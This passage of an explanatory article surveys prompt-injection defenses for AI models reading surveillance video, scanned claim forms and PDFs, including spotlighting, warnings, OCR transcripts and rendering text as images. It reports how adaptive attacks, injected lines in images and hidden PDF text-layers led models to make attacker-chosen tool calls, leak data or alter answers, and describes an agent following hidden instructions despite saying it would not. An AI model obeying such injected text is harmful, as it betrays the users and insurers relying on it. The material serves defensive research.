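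Separate streams don't prevent forgery either, because an attacker who can alter the video may also be able to alter the list of values. The security chapter of DICOM (2026) states that the underlying protocols specify no integrity protection for the streams and that DICOM adds none. It says that man-in-the-middle attacks and message insertion, which are the attacks Zhang and colleagues have in mind, "have not been analyzed", and it leaves that analysis to each hospital.

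Digital signatures could fill this gap. The sender computes a signature from the data with a secret key, and the receiver can detect any later change. SVTA's *VSI/EMSG Validation* describes a method for live video in which the receiver verifies the sender's credentials and then checks a signature on each short segment. Signatures can require little extra bandwidth. Unified Streaming's *When a Man-in-the-Middle tries crashing the live streaming party* (2026) reports an increase of 0.56% for the company's own prototype, compared with about 5% for an earlier method.

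That method follows a specification from C2PA, an industry coalition for media provenance, and does not yet suit the operating room. According to IBC's *Open Source C2PA live-streaming ingestion with WebRTC using Digitally Signed Content* (2026), the specification for live video covers only one family of file formats. DICOM's live streams use a different transport. The IBC presentation proposes embedding signatures in the compressed video itself, which might extend the method to more systems.

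Signing would also stop attacks that involve no text, such as replacing the live picture with earlier footage. But it protects the video only after the endoscopy unit signs it. If an attacker has taken over the unit, it will sign the forged readout.

A valid signature also doesn't make a statement true. C2PA says its credentials show only whether provenance information is valid and free from tampering. If a pressure sensor is working, knowing that a reading came from it may be enough. But a genuine bleeding detector can miss a bleed, so the model should weigh even a signed report of no bleeding against the video.

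## Scanned documents: delimiters, spotlighting and warnings

Signatures do little to make a scanned insurance claim trustworthy, because the person who would sign the form may be the attacker, whereas a hospital can trust the machine that signs a pressure reading. But the insurer's software can identify the form as coming from outside the company. The simplest defenses give the model that information by marking the outside text, adding a warning, or both.

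### Three ways to mark a sentence

Researchers at Microsoft named the marking approach spotlighting. *Defending Against Indirect Prompt Injection Attacks With Spotlighting* (Hines, Lopez and colleagues, 2024) described three variants for ordinary text. In each, the prompt explains the marking and tells the model never to obey instructions in the marked text. Suppose a claim arrives as typed text containing the sentence "The pipe burst on 3 May."

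| Variant | What the model receives |
|---|---|
| Delimiting | `<<The pipe burst on 3 May.>>` |
| Datamarking | `The^pipe^burst^on^3^May.` |
| Encoding | `VGhlIHBpcGUgYnVyc3Qgb24gMyBNYXku` |

Delimiting puts one symbol before the document and another after it. An attacker who learns the symbols can put the closing one inside the document, so the text after it seems to come from the application. Hines and colleagues included delimiting only for comparison and advise against using it.

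Datamarking replaces each space with a marker, so markers throughout the text show that it came from outside. An attack written without spaces would contain no markers, so the team recommends inserting them at random points between tokens. The marker can also change with every request. If it consists of k characters drawn at random from a set of N, an attacker has a 1 in Nᵏ chance of guessing it. Five characters from a set of 30 give about 24 million possibilities.

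Encoding rewrites the whole text, here in base64, a standard code that turns every three bytes into four characters. The model has to decode the text before it can use it. A simple letter-substitution cipher would be a bad choice because an attacker could write gibberish that the cipher turns into a plain command.

The original results are dated, since the newest model tested was GPT-4 from June 2023. The team wrote 1,000 documents containing injected instructions to reply with a single keyword. When GPT-3.5 Turbo summarized them, the attack success rate was between 50% and 60% without a defense and about half that with delimiters. It was 3.1% with datamarking and 0.0% with encoding. Datamarking did not lower the model's scores on four language benchmarks. Encoding sharply lowered GPT-3.5's scores because the model made decoding mistakes, although GPT-4 handled most of the tests.

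Microsoft offers spotlighting with base64 as an option for models on its Foundry platform, off by default. According to the documentation, spotlighting adds tokens and can push large documents over the input limit. The model also sometimes mentions the encoding to users who haven't asked about it.

Another drawback of spotlighting is that it marks the whole source, so a note the insurance clerk penciled on the page would get the same marker as the claimant's injected line. The clerk would have to type the note into the prompt instead.

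### Broken tokens

Hines and colleagues hoped that the markers would remind the model where the text came from, but admitted that they did not clearly understand why spotlighting helps. Shi, Lin and colleagues at Google DeepMind later studied this in *Lessons from Defending Gemini Against Indirect Prompt Injections* (2025), inserting a special token into emails at every eighth character. After varying the settings, they concluded that spotlighting works mainly by interrupting the tokenization of the attack.

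A common word normally reaches the model as a single token, but a marker in the middle splits it into fragments. The model can still summarize the fragments fairly well but is much less likely to act on a command made of them. If this explanation is right, the markers do not really teach the model whom to obey. The team expects the method to work poorly against attacks in Chinese or Japanese, where a single character can be a whole word. The method also roughly doubles the number of tokens in the marked text.

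On Gemini 1.5 Flash, spotlighting reduced the success of three automated attacks from 82–98% to 0–3%. Part of this reduction came from the model returning empty answers, which it did for 68% of the inputs for one attack and 44% for another. On the larger Gemini 1.5 Pro, one attack still succeeded 33% of the time. The quality of summaries of harmless emails did not change much on either model.

Those attacks had not taken the defense into account. Shi and colleagues tested Gemini 2.0 with both static and adaptive attacks. The model fetched a calendar event containing an injection designed to make it leak a passport number from earlier in the conversation. The static attacks came from a search against the undefended model, and the adaptive ones from a search with the defense switched on. Of the three search methods, Actor Critic and TAP produce attacks in natural language, while Beam Search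 produces odd strings of tokens.

| Attack method | No defense | Spotlighting, static | Spotlighting, adaptive | Warning, static | Warning, adaptive |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Actor Critic | 97% | 18% | 82% | 6% | 8% |
| Beam Search | 99% | 13% | 65% | 0% | 0% |
| TAP | 100% | 75% | 82% | 1% | 11% |

With only the static tests, spotlighting would have looked useful against two of the three attacks.

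The warning did far better, and the team thinks it helped that the warning came after the untrusted content. Another test, on Gemini 1.5 Flash, supports this. Putting a description of prompt injection in the system prompt left the attack success rate at 98%, but putting it after the email lowered the rate to 63%. However, adding defensive text after the email also made summaries of harmless emails worse, reducing their quality score from 0.29 to 0.20 or even 0.12.

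The warning's low figures are also partly due to its wording. The attack tried to steal private information, and the warning told the model not to reveal any. An insurer couldn't use this warning with an agent that has to send a claimant's address to a plumber. Shi and colleagues suspect the warning is overfitted to their simple test, so the 0–11% range is not a fair estimate for warnings in general.

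More recent measurements of spotlighting are discouraging even without adaptive attacks. In *RAISED*, Dhouib, Elliker and colleagues (2026) tested it on AgentDojo, a benchmark in which AI agents handle tasks such as email, banking and travel while reading text that may contain injections. With spotlighting, the attack success rate rose slightly against the open model Gemma 4 12B, from 39.5% to 43.9%, and barely changed against Nemotron 3 Nano, from 11.7% to 11.4%.

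### When the attacker moves second

Like spotlighting, many other defenses fail against adaptive attacks. In *The Attacker Moves Second*, Nasr, Carlini and colleagues (2025) tested twelve published defenses, some against prompt injection and some against jailbreaks, in which the user tries to get forbidden output. Their adaptive attacks succeeded more than 90% of the time against most of the defenses, although most of the original papers had reported attack success rates near zero.

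The automated attacks all run in a loop that proposes candidate attacks, tries them against the defended model, scores the results, and uses the scores to propose better candidates. In the version used on spotlighting, a language model suggests the changes. On AgentDojo, the benchmark's own fixed attacks succeeded as little as 1% of the time against spotlighting, but this adaptive attack succeeded more than 95% of the time. The team also ran a public competition with over 500 participants, who found 265 successful attacks on spotlighting. The human attackers collectively succeeded in all of a selected set of scenarios, while the automated search succeeded in 69% of them.

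In *Adaptive Attacks Break Defenses Against Indirect Prompt Injection Attacks on LLM Agents*, Zhan, Fang and colleagues similarly bypassed all eight defenses they tested, with success rates consistently above 50%.

Nasr and colleagues describe their version of spotlighting as special delimiters, the variant that Hines and colleagues had already advised against. Google tested markers inserted throughout the text, and the result was nearly as bad. Neither test included base64, so there is no figure for how the variant with the best original results performs under adaptive attack.

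Nasr's team assumed an attacker with a lot of computing power and full knowledge of the defense. The dishonest claimant may have neither, but that is less reassuring when an insurer processes thousands of forms, because one person can develop an attack and many can use it. Shi and colleagues put the cost of a highly successful attack on undefended Gemini 2.0 Flash at less than $10.

### What can be marked in a scan?

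All of these experiments used text. A scan reaches the model as patches of pixels, so the three variants need some translation.

Delimiting carries over best to scanned documents, because the application can identify where the image begins and ends, and the prompt can declare everything inside it untrusted. In one respect this is better than delimiting text, because the claimant cannot type a closing symbol into the prompt. The claimant can still draw one on the form, and the model may mistake it for a real one. In the text experiments on role confusion, a passage's style influenced a model more than the real tags around it.

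Datamarking has no obvious equivalent for images, since visual tokens have no spaces to replace. An application could tint the page or print a faint pattern over it, so that every patch carried a sign of its origin. Nobody appears to have published a test of marks drawn on the image itself, and Google's explanation gives reason to doubt that they would work well. If markers help mainly by breaking words into unfamiliar tokens, a tint would not have that effect, and the vision encoder already cuts the page into patches without regard to where words begin. A pattern heavy enough to stop the model from reading a command would also make it harder to read the text it needs, such as the sum claimed.

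Text in a scan can't be Base64-encoded until OCR has converted it to characters. Once the application has a transcript, it can use any of the three spotlighting variants on it. *Unvalidated Trust* (2025) similarly proposes keeping overlays and OCR output in separate segments of the model's input and applying more scrutiny to regions of doubtful origin. The paper offers this as a design suggestion, without measurements to support it.

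OCR can misread handwriting, and a plain transcript may not show which box a tick belongs to. For those reasons an application may want to send the image along with the transcript. But then the injected line arrives twice, marked in the transcript and unmarked in the image. (Sending only the transcript is a different defense, with its own costs.)

### Seven defenses on document images

The most useful comparison for scanned documents comes from *Repeat-After-Me* (Chen, Tsai and colleagues, November 2026), which used 100 images from DocVQA, a public collection of questions about documents. Each task gave the model a question about the page and access to a tool that the question did not require, such as one for paying a bill. The attack adds a short line of text to the image, and a language model keeps rewording it until the target model makes the tool call the attacker wants. An attempt counted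 as successful only if the model called the right tool with exactly the right arguments.

This is a demanding goal, and older attacks with text or altered pixels succeeded at most 18% of the time on the same three commercial models. The new attack did much better, and the table shows its success rate with each defense.

| Defense | What it does | GPT-5.5 | Claude Opus 4.7 | Gemini 3.1 Pro |
|---|---|---|---|---|
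| None | | 47% | 47% | 85% |
| Treat image as data | System prompt says that instructions in images are not from the user | 36% | 11% | 14% |
| Tool restriction by prompt | System prompt allows tool calls only if the user's own message requires them | 46% | 8% | 18% |
| Compression | Saves the image as a low-quality JPEG | 21% | 24% | 65% |
| Downsampling | Halves the resolution, then enlarges the image again | 4% | 25% | 57% |
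| Filtered OCR | Adds a transcript, leaving out suspected injections | 38% | 19% | 46% |
| Filtered OCR with warning | Also tells the model not to follow instructions found only in the image | 32% | 3% | 16% |
| Unfiltered OCR between warnings | Adds a full transcript with a warning before and after it | 21% | 6% | 5% |

Each figure comes from 100 images, so chance alone could shift a figure near 50% by about ten points either way. Chance could explain the difference between 3% and 6% for Claude, but the difference between 46% and 4% for GPT-5.5 is too large for that.

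Gemini's figures are harder to compare with the others because it started at 85%. Dividing each figure by the one in the first row gives the share of successful attacks that still worked against the defense, assuming that a defense never makes a failed attack succeed. With "treat image as data", that share was 16% for Gemini, 23% for Claude and 77% for GPT-5.5.

### Why the results differ between models

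The two prompt defenses worked well on Claude and Gemini and badly on GPT-5.5. Chen and colleagues don't explain this. It may be partly because the setup already told every model to call the tool only if the user's request explicitly required it. The tool restriction repeats that rule at greater length, and every attack in the test had already succeeded against the shorter version. But the repetition helped Claude and Gemini, so it can't fully explain the difference. GPT-5.5's 46% is especially poor given that the restriction described the kind of injection used in the test.

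The model may or may not follow these rules. Software outside the model could block the call regardless of the model's output, which is a much stronger tool restriction.

Compression and downsampling work by making the injected line hard to read. Liu and colleagues cite earlier research linking the success of text attacks to font size and image quality, and the experiments by Chen's team are consistent with it. On undefended models, small or faint injected text was much less effective against GPT-5.5 and Claude, while Gemini followed it almost as often as larger, clearer text. Gemini probably reads poor text better, or needs to make out less of it before it complies. Reducing image quality therefore helped Gemini least, with 67% of the attacks surviving downsampling. For GPT-5.5, downsampling was the best defense in the table, with only 9% surviving.

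That 4% figure is still a weak basis for a defense. An attacker who expects blurring can write more legibly, but the policy number remains in small print, so stronger blurring would damage the user's own text before the attacker's. As with the faint text in the cancer experiment, the protection also lasts only while models read poorly.

The three OCR defenses used a smaller model, GPT-5-mini, to transcribe the page. All three kept the image in the input, so the main model could still read the original injection. OCR gave the most consistent reductions only in the versions with warnings, although Chen and colleagues write this of OCR in general. Averaged over the three models, filtered OCR alone left attack success at 34%, compared with 20% for "treat image as data" and 24% for the tool restriction. A clean transcript does little to stop the model from following the injection in the image.

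With the added warning, the model can use the transcript as a reference copy. If a sentence appears in the image but not in the transcript, the filter removed it and the model should not follow it. Adding the warning lowered the average to 17%. The method depends on the filter, though, because an injection that the filter misses appears in both places and looks genuine.

Unfiltered OCR between warnings had the lowest average, 11%. It is essentially delimiting applied to a transcript of the scan. The injected line remains in the transcript, but the text is labeled as untrusted, which seems to make the model somewhat less likely to follow the same words in the image. This explanation is plausible but not established, because the team did not test the same warnings around the image without a transcript. The improvement over "treat image as data" could come from the wording or from the repetition.

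### Accuracy on harmless documents

The comparison reports only attack success for the seven defenses, not accuracy on clean documents, so an insurer can't tell from the table which defense to choose. Accuracy would have been easy to measure because DocVQA comes with questions and answers.

These defenses probably have quite different drawbacks. Downsampling throws away three quarters of the pixels, and enlarging the image does not bring them back. On a claim form, the model might then read an 8 as a 3 in the sum claimed, and its answer would look just as confident. The "treat image as data" prompt shouldn't stop the model from reading the sum, but a model that follows it would ignore the clerk's penciled request for euros. A tool restriction would cause a similar problem if the clerk had penciled in "email the claimant about the receipts".

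A filter could drop the printed line asking for receipts because it is an instruction. The version with a warning would then present the insurer's own form as suspicious. Unfiltered OCR avoids that error but requires an extra model call and a longer input for every page.

Text experiments suggest that prompt defenses can lower a model's performance even when there is no attack. In tests by Dhouib and colleagues, spotlighting lowered Gemma's success on ordinary AgentDojo tasks from 84.5% to 80.4%. It also lowered the score on an office-work benchmark from 55.9% to 50.4%, but raised the score on a benchmark of conversations with tool use from 65.4% to 69.2%. A different defense, which repeats the user's request after the untrusted text, cut Gemma's score on a function-calling benchmark from 57% to 33%. None of these tests used scans, so they don't show how much these defenses would affect performance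 on scanned documents.

### Attacks that know about the defense

Chen and colleagues developed every image in the table against a model without the defense, and they say they did not adapt the attacks afterward. The figures therefore show how well old attacks carry over to a newly defended model, as do the static columns in Google's table.

The same paper gives further direct evidence from a simulation of OpenClaw, an open-source AI agent that people can connect to Discord, a chat service. OpenClaw forbids the model to follow instructions in outside data through its system prompt, and wraps messages from strangers in further warnings. Chen's team let the attack adapt to this setup. With text messages alone, attacks never succeeded against GPT-5.5 and succeeded in 32% of cases against Gemini 3.1 Pro. When the attacker could also send an image, the rates rose to 90% and 100%. The researchers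 then made one of the attacks work on a real OpenClaw agent.

This attacker controlled a text message as well as the image, which a claimant with a paper form does not, so the result can't replace rerunning the seven defenses. But warnings failed almost completely against an adaptive attack on two of the models in the table, including Gemini, for which the prompt defenses had looked good. The 5% and 6% in the last row probably wouldn't hold up much better. *Render Before Reading* (2026) optimized attacks directly against image delivery, showing that adaptive testing is practical for page images.

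The adaptive search takes up to 1,600 queries per image, but the attacker doesn't have to repeat it for every form. When Chen's team copied successful injections onto other documents with other questions, about two thirds still worked on the same model, so the claimant doesn't need to know exactly what the clerk will ask.

### Sending the scan as tool output

In all the DocVQA tests, the image was part of the user's message, as when someone attaches a scan to a chat. Some interfaces, including OpenAI's, also let an application return an image as the result of a tool call. The clerk would then type only a claim number, and the model would call a tool to fetch the scan. Chen and colleagues suggest that their attack would be less effective in a tool result, because models are trained to give tool output less authority than the user's words. They did not test this, and nobody else seems to have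 published a comparison.

The idea makes sense because it would stop labeling a stranger's form as the user's own message, and the small print would stay readable because the pixels don't change. But the text results are a reason not to expect too much. The injections in Google's calendar experiment also arrived as tool output, and without a defense they succeeded 97–100% of the time against Gemini 2.0. Models have had more training since then, but it is unclear how much of it used images in tool results. A model might have learned to distrust commands in a tool's text output but not in images the tool returns.

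A simple first test would send the same 100 images both ways, with the same questions, and then let the attack adapt to the tool version. It should also include pages with a genuine note from the user, because if the tool label works as intended, the model will give the clerk's penciled note no more authority than the claimant's.

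## Documents turned into page images as a defense

When a claimant sends an email or fills in a web form, the insurer's application receives text rather than a scan. The application can render this text, turning it into page images before the model reads it. *Render Before Reading*, by researchers at ETH Zurich and Leiden University, proposed this in September 2026 as a defense against prompt injection, on the theory that models are less likely to follow a command in an image than one in text.

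The defense doesn't help with documents that are already images, as the researchers acknowledge. But tests of it give a model the same words as text and as an image, and comparing the results shows how far models treat text in images as instructions.

### Why a picture might be safer

The researchers gave six models pairs of harmless but conflicting instructions, such as one to reply in French and one to reply in German. One instruction was typed and the other was in an image. Given either instruction alone, the models almost always followed it. Given both, every model favored the typed one, by a factor ranging from 2 for Claude Haiku 4.5 to 300 for Kimi-K2.6.

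The team's explanation is that developers train models to follow instructions almost entirely with typed examples, while images appear in training mostly as things to describe or answer questions about. Speech seems to have a similar effect. When the team had a synthetic voice read the untrusted text aloud, the attack success rate against GPT-Audio Mini fell from 27.3% to 1.3%.

The defense, called Pictionary, renders untrusted text as a black-on-white image and sends the image instead of the text. The system prompt, the user's request and the tool descriptions stay as text. An application usually can't tell which tool outputs an attacker has influenced, so it renders all of them as images. As with a scan, the attacker can't type a closing symbol that ends the image and puts the words after it outside.

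### Fixed and adaptive attacks

The team tested ten models on two benchmarks. In DirectInject, which the team built, a user asks questions about a document they supply, and the document contains an injected instruction to make an unrelated tool call. In AgentDojo, the injection is in a tool's output, and an attack counts only if the agent does exactly what the attacker specified. The team tried seven fixed attack templates on both benchmarks and counted a case as compromised if any of them worked.

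Rendering documents as page images never raised the attack success rate, but its benefit varied widely. On DirectInject, the rate fell from 75% to zero for GPT-5.4 mini, from 98% to 55% for Gemini 3.1 Pro, and from 100% to 64% for Grok 4.3.

The adaptive tests were unusually thorough. One program trained a small model to write short additions to existing attacks, and another had an AI agent write and revise whole attacks. Seven experienced human testers also spent 144 hours looking for attacks, at a cost of about $20,000. Both programs and the testers could develop attacks directly against the rendered version. The team then pooled all the attacks and tried them on each model, both as text and as images. The table shows the AgentDojo attack success rates for text and then for images.

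| Model | Seven fixed attacks | Pooled adaptive attacks |
|---|---|---|
| Claude Opus 4.7 | 0.0% → 0.0% | 14.3% → 11.9% |
| Claude Haiku 4.5 | 1.5% → 0.8% | 97.6% → 9.5% |
| GPT-5.5 | 0.8% → 0.0% | 19.0% → 16.7% |
| GPT-5.4 mini | 29.2% → 7.7% | 83.3% → 31.0% |
| Kimi-K2.6 | 50.8% → 12.3% | 77.8% → 40.0% |
| Gemini 3.1 Flash Lite | 90.0% → 49.2% | 100.0% → 97.8% |

The fixed attacks cover 130 cases from several kinds of work, while the pooled attacks cover only about 45 banking cases, so the columns measure somewhat different things. With so few cases, the drops for Claude Opus 4.7 and GPT-5.5 are only one case each.

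The defense worked very well for Claude Haiku 4.5. It was almost useless for Gemini 3.1 Flash Lite against a determined attacker, although tests with fixed attacks had suggested that it halved that model's risk. An insurer would therefore have to run adaptive tests on its own model, because neither the average across models nor the results from fixed attacks predict how well rendering will work.

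The researchers also compared rendering with DataFilter, which uses a model to rewrite the document and remove injections. With three attack templates, the attack success rate was 3.6% on each of three models under rendering, and 12.5% to 32.1% under DataFilter. But those templates were not tailored to either defense. Attacks adapted to rendering succeeded 17.8% of the time against GPT-5.4 mini on DirectInject.

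### What rendering costs

Rendering hardly affected tasks that need only the gist of a document. On τ²-Bench, a benchmark of customer-service conversations, the task success rates of three models fell by 0.9 to 2.1 percentage points. On AgentDojo without attacks, most models stayed within about three points of their text scores. The largest loss was 9 points, for Gemini 3.1 Flash Lite, and Claude Haiku 4.5 gained 7.

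Exact copying loses more accuracy. The team asked models to transcribe rendered pages and checked the words containing digits, email addresses or web links. Claude Haiku 4.5 copied 92.7% of them exactly from images and 100% from text, while Claude Opus 4.7 made no errors in either form. Many of the mistakes were in long runs of digits, such as a missing or extra zero in a bank account number.

Such errors also block a few attacks by accident, since a transfer to a misread account doesn't count as a success. When the researchers counted attempts with wrong details as successes, attack success on images rose by up to 6 points, which is too little to explain the protection.

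Coding agents constantly need to copy text exactly, because editing a file requires quoting the existing line character for character. When every tool output was rendered as an image, the share of edits that failed because of a misquoted line rose from 0.8% to 37.4% for Claude Haiku 4.5. Agents can retry failed edits, so the effect on final results was smaller. On SWE-bench Verified, a set of real software repairs, Haiku's success rate fell from 66% to 57% and GPT-5.4 mini's from 66% to 56%, while Kimi-K2.6 stayed at 65%.

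Images also cost more to process than text. A typical tool result on τ²-Bench takes about 60 tokens as text but 700 to 1,350 as an image. The total bill rose by only 26% to 55% because system prompts and tool descriptions, which don't change, make up much of an agent's input. Long outputs need several pages. Claude Haiku 4.5 completed 14% of a set of tasks when long outputs were put in one tall image, in many cases because the interface rejected the image. It completed 99% when the same outputs were split into pages.

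### The same 191 documents in two forms

In November 2026, Liu and colleagues examined the attacker's goal more closely. They took 191 English documents with questions (research papers, texts from various fields, and sets of passages that the reader has to combine) and gave each document to six models, once as text and once as page images. The goal of the injected instruction was to append a marker to the answer, put the answer into a prescribed format, or replace the answer with a fixed phrase.

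The system prompt labeled the document untrusted and the user's message marked where it began and ended, so rendering was used in addition to a warning and delimiters. The attack columns in the table give success rates for documents supplied as text and then as images. The last two columns give clean utility, with the image score as a percentage of the text score.

| Model | Append | Reformat | Replace | Utility: ordinary questions | Utility: two passages combined |
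|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen3-VL-8B | 73.8% → 5.0% | 71.7% → 11.4% | 98.7% → 78.0% | 99 | 62 |
| GPT-5-nano | 78.0% → 0.0% | 72.1% → 0.0% | 29.5% → 1.1% | 99 | 89 |
| Claude Haiku 5.5 | 2.5% → 0.0% | 5.1% → 0.0% | 0.9% → 0.0% | 102 | 103 |
| Gemini 3.1 Flash-Lite | 94.0% → 47.3% | 97.9% → 59.8% | 30.6% → 0.2% | 100 | 101 |
| GLM-5.3-Flash | 65.1% → 4.5% | 61.6% → 1.9% | 0.2% → 0.0% | 99 | 101 |
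| DeepSeek V4.1 Flash | 64.9% → 0.6% | 89.3% → 6.7% | 3.6% → 0.0% | 93 | 97 |

Despite the warning and the delimiters, five of the six models appended the attacker's marker at least 64% of the time when the document was text. The sixth, Claude Haiku 5.5, resisted almost every attack whether the document was text or an image, so rendering could add little protection.

An evaluator who tested only the append attack would conclude that rendering makes Qwen fairly safe and leaves Gemini vulnerable. Testing only replacement would give the opposite ranking. Most models may follow an append instruction more readily because the user still gets a correct answer, whereas replacement means abandoning the user's question. Both attacks matter to an insurer, because a replaced answer could recommend payment and an appended line could add a false remark to an otherwise accurate summary.

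Poor reading doesn't fully explain why models resist commands on rendered pages. On the 46 documents where Qwen's answer was perfect with both text and images, it appended the marker in 72.4% of cases with text and 3.4% with images.

The last column shows the most serious loss. Qwen did as well on pages as on text when the answer was in one place, but when it had to combine two passages, its score on pages was only 62% of its score on text. Claims work often requires combining passages. To notice that a receipt is missing, for example, the model has to connect the threshold printed on one page with an expense listed on another. Four of the models lost little or nothing on these questions, so an insurer could avoid most of the loss by choosing one of them.

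### Legibility and repeated attempts

Clearer pages are easier to attack. For Qwen, larger type and higher resolution each raised the replacement attack's success rate by more than 25 percentage points. Coarse pages gave more protection, but they also lowered Qwen's score on clean questions from 48.7 at the default setting to 42.2 at the coarsest.

An application that renders a document as an image chooses the typeface and resolution, but someone filling in a paper form can write as large and as clearly as they like. This is another reason not to apply these low success rates to scans.

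Trying several commands also helps the attacker. Liu and colleagues prepared a set of differently worded commands and counted a document as compromised if any of the first k worked. For appending, the attack success rate against Qwen was 37 points lower with images than with text when k was 1, but only 3 points lower when k was 8. The protection from images also largely disappeared for Gemini on appending and reformatting, but not for GPT-5-nano.

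A simple calculation shows how this can happen. If one attempt succeeds with probability p and attempts are independent, the chance that at least one of k attempts succeeds is

1 − (1 − p)ᵏ

Suppose each attack attempt succeeds 72% of the time with text and 35% of the time with images. If attempts are independent, the chance that at least one of eight succeeds is almost 100% with text and 97% with images, so the gap shrinks from 37 percentage points to 3. These success rates are made up, and real attempts aren't independent, but the example shows that rendering documents as images can halve the success rate per attempt and still offer little protection against someone who can keep trying. Rendering works much better when the success rate per attempt is close to zero, as with GPT-5-nano.

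### Reading a command without obeying it

If an attack fails, the model may have missed the command or may have read it and carried on with the user's task. Liu and colleagues ran three tests on the same documents to find out which. They asked models to transcribe the injected passage, asked them to identify what it requested, and separately gave them the user's ordinary question to see whether they executed the command. These are the results for page images:

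| Model and attacker's goal | Transcribed | Identified | Executed |
|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen3-VL-8B, append | 66.9% | 6.7% | 0.0% |
| Qwen3-VL-8B, replace | 75.6% | 48.9% | 76.7% |
| GPT-5-nano, append | 51.8% | 64.4% | 0.0% |
| GPT-5-nano, replace | 36.6% | 85.6% | 2.2% |
| Gemini 3.1 Flash-Lite, append | 91.1% | 91.1% | 37.8% |
| Gemini 3.1 Flash-Lite, replace | 95.6% | 98.9% | 0.0% |

Gemini could read nearly every replacement command but executed none, which rules out illegibility as a general explanation, at least for Gemini. Low transcription scores are harder to interpret. When Qwen received the replacement command as text and had to transcribe it, it obeyed the command instead in 89 of 90 cases. These counted as transcription failures, although Qwen had plainly read the command.

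In another experiment, the researchers changed only the user's message, which either prohibited or permitted the operation requested in the document without restating it. With permission, Gemini carried out the append and reformat commands on the page every time, and Qwen carried them out much more often than before. GPT-5-nano nearly always complied when the document was text but still complied far less often when it was an image.

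This mostly helps the clerk with the pencil, who can type a sentence telling the model to follow the note in the margin. But GPT-5-nano might still ignore the note, because it also resists image commands that its user wants followed. This kind of permission also doesn't specify whose instructions to follow. Each test page carried only one command, so the experiment didn't test what a model does when a page contains both the clerk's note and the claimant's injected line.

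The argument that models read these commands and decline to obey them also has a gap. Asking a model to transcribe a passage, or permitting it to carry out the command there, makes it look at the text. A model answering an ordinary question might pay no attention to the line, and then it couldn't report the attack to an insurer that wants to hear about it.

### A command that spreads across the page

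Qwen's weights are public, so Liu and colleagues could also examine how information from a command moves through the model. Through a mechanism called attention, a language model draws on other positions in its input as it computes each new word. The researchers blocked attention from every other position to the positions holding the command, in all layers of the language model, and measured how often the attack still worked.

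| Positions blocked | Text, append | Text, reformat | Image, append | Image, reformat |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 90.6% | 83.3% | 53.1% | 79.2% |
| As many positions elsewhere | 93.8% | 86.5% | 49.0% | 80.2% |
| The command | 0.0% | 0.0% | 46.9% | 76.0% |
| The whole page with the command | – | – | 0.0% | 0.0% |

Blocking the command stopped the attack completely when the document was text, but when it was an image, this was no more effective than blocking the same number of positions elsewhere. The command must therefore have influenced the answer through other parts of the page.

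The likely route is the vision encoder, which mixes information across the patches of a page before the language model receives them. The vectors for the ruled lines and the coffee stain may therefore already contain information from the claimant's injected text.

A further test supports this. The researchers kept the command's own positions blocked and replaced the vectors for the rest of the page with those from a second version of the page. The two versions were identical outside the command, so any difference between these vectors could only have come from the encoder. When the second version contained no command, the attack stopped working. When it contained a command with a different code word, Qwen's answers used that code word instead.

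The order of the steps is therefore critical for defenses that target one region. If a detector had found the injected line and the application had then hidden the visual tokens at that spot, the attack in this experiment would have worked almost as often as before. Painting over the line before the encoder runs should stop the attack, because the encoder then can't spread the line's content to other patches. Marking a region as untrusted has the same problem as hiding tokens if the whole page goes through the encoder together. An insurer could instead cut out the boxes that the claimant fills in and encode them as separate images, although the model might then lose track of which box belongs to which label.

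Detecting the command, as opposed to removing it, may require looking at only one region, because a simple classifier could identify the attacker's code word from the vectors at the command's own position in 98% of image runs. These results come from a single small model, and encoders that share less information between patches may behave differently.

### Why transcripts helped in one study and hurt in another

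If page images are safer than text, converting them back into text with OCR should increase the risk again, and for Qwen it did. Liu and colleagues replaced the page images of 89 documents containing append or reformat commands with OCR transcripts, and the rate at which Qwen executed the commands rose from 1.1% to 41.8%. With the original text, the rate was 71.0%. Correcting the OCR errors inside the command hardly changed how often Qwen executed it, though it did help Qwen copy the attacker's marker exactly.

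But in Chen and colleagues' tests on scanned documents, putting an unfiltered transcript between two warnings was one of the better defenses. The two set-ups differ in almost every way.

| | Liu and colleagues | Chen and colleagues |
|---|---|---|
| Models | Qwen3-VL-8B | GPT-5.5, Claude Opus 4.7, Gemini 3.1 Pro |
| Role of the transcript | Replaces the image | Accompanies the image |
| Warnings | In the system prompt | Directly before and after the transcript |
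| Attack | Fixed wording | Wording optimized on the image alone |
| Attacker's goal | A change to the answer | An exact tool call |
| Success with the image alone | 1.1% | 47%, 47%, 85% |
| Success with the transcript | 41.8% | 21%, 6%, 5% |

Much of the conflict comes from the different starting points. The fixed commands almost never worked on Qwen as images, so their success rate could hardly fall any further. Chen's team began with attacks that already worked on the image alone, so any change to the input could break some of them.

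The warnings probably explain part of the remaining difference, although Qwen's system prompt also described the source as untrusted. Chen's warnings were right next to the transcript, and his team tested newer and larger models, on which warnings may have more effect.

So the results don't contradict each other, and neither supports the idea that a transcript is safer than an image. An insurer that replaces its scans with plain transcripts puts the claimant's words in the form that models follow most readily. If the application needs a transcript, for example to search it, the evidence favors putting warnings around it. A proper comparison would test the same models on the image, the transcript, and both together, each with and without the warnings, and adapt the attack to each version.

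### A quiz question that nobody could see

Besides the instructions for drawing the page, a PDF can contain a layer of text for searching, copying and reading aloud. This text does not have to match what the page shows.

*The Attack That Arrived as a Footnote* (Howard, 2026) shows how easily invisible text in a file can mislead an assistant. Howard made two versions of an algebra quiz that looked identical on the page, with five problems and an optional challenge, but the text layer of one also contained a sixth problem, an ordinary quadratic equation. He asked Claude and OpenAI's Codex for a complete answer sheet. Both solved what was on the page, and when given the modified file, they also solved the sixth problem.

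Both assistants noticed that the sixth problem was missing from the printed page. The text layer also contained more suspicious requests, including one for the assistant's identity, and neither assistant visibly complied with those. Codex wrote that it was treating embedded notes to AI systems as content, not instructions, but then solved the sixth problem anyway. The sixth problem was accepted because it looked like part of the user's own request. Howard ran each condition only once per assistant, so the test shows that this can happen but gives little evidence of how often.

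Larger tests suggest the underlying mismatch is common. Liu and Ming (2026), in *What Users See Is Not What Models Read*, built PDFs with 25 kinds of mismatch between the visible page and the extracted text. Some hid extra text, but others left every word visible and changed only the order or the letters that software extracts, so a filter for hidden text would not catch them. The planted material was false statements and wrong answers, so these were injected claims. All seven commercial services tested in March 2026 failed on some of the mismatches, from 12 of the 25 kinds for Gemini 3 to 21 for GPT-5.4. The software that unpacks the file mattered more than the model, and three Claude models of very different ability failed on the same 15 kinds.

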